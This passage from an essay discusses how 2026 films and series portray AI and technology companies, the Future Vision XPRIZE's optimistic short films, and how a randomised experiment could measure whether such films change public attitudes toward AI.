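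Besides *Artificial*, Infobae lists four Hollywood films and series of 2026 that it describes as portraying technology and its makers as greedy, reckless or dangerous. AMC's series *The Audacity* follows the boss of a data-mining company, and *Cupertino*, a CBS drama due in October, is about lawyers who take on Silicon Valley. In the film *Mercy*, a detective has ninety minutes to convince an AI judge that he did not murder his wife. The fourth is *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*.

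That description is too simple for *Mercy*, where the AI judge ends up helping the accused man and the real culprits are human. It fits *The Audacity* better, but its data-mining boss would be an unpleasant character even without AI. In Aaron Sorkin's *The Social Reckoning*, about the employee who leaked Facebook's internal research, the fault also lies with a company's decisions rather than a rebellious machine.

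*The Gifted* is not a rebuttal to these films' criticism of technology companies, because its inventor is a child rather than a company with shareholders. A viewer could love the boy's AI and still leave *Artificial* distrusting the companies that would sell one like it. Diamandis assumes that films like these can change what the public wants, as does Chow in his TIME article on films about technology villains.

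### What the sponsors have counted

No sponsor appears to have published evidence that its films change audiences' opinions. The organisers of the Future Vision XPRIZE have reported the number of entries and the result of a public vote, in which people compared the fifty films two at a time. *The Gifted* won that too, and with it another $50,000. The voters had chosen to take part in a contest for optimistic science fiction, and nobody asked what they thought of AI before or after watching, so the vote shows only which trailer they preferred. *Sweetwater* has had a premiere and festival screenings, and missed the Oscar shortlist for short films (Book and Film Globe's *Google's AI Oscar-Bait Is Not the Only Place*), but none of this measures its effect on viewers.

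The competition has nevertheless produced fifty hopeful films of three minutes or less, which are well suited to an experiment. Researchers could ask volunteers about AI, then randomly assign them to watch a hopeful film, a dystopian trailer of the same length, or a trailer unrelated to technology. Spreading the volunteers across all fifty films would test hopeful films in general, whereas the *Robot and Frank* experiment tested only one. They could repeat the questions straight after the film and again six months later, when any priming would have worn off.

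The sample would have to be large. If half of the people who saw the unrelated trailer were more worried than hopeful about AI, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each of the three groups, or 4,700 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of five percentage points in another group. If a third dropped out before the last questionnaire, the researchers would have to start with about 7,000. At ten dollars a person, this would cost $70,000, less than the competition paid each runner-up. Detecting a fall of two points would take about 9,800 people in each group.

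Researchers would need to measure risk perception and policy attitudes separately. They could also ask everyone to describe a good future with AI, and have readers who didn't know which film each person had seen count the concrete details. A hopeful film might well make those descriptions more detailed without changing people's opinions. That would be a success for Javorsky, who wants people to be able to imagine a future worth steering towards, but it might not be for a company hoping to sell AI.

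Measuring the effect of the finished feature will be harder, since most people who buy a ticket to *The Gifted* will probably already like the idea. Researchers could address this by offering free tickets to a random half of a large sample, then comparing everyone who was offered a ticket, including those who didn't go, with everyone who wasn't.
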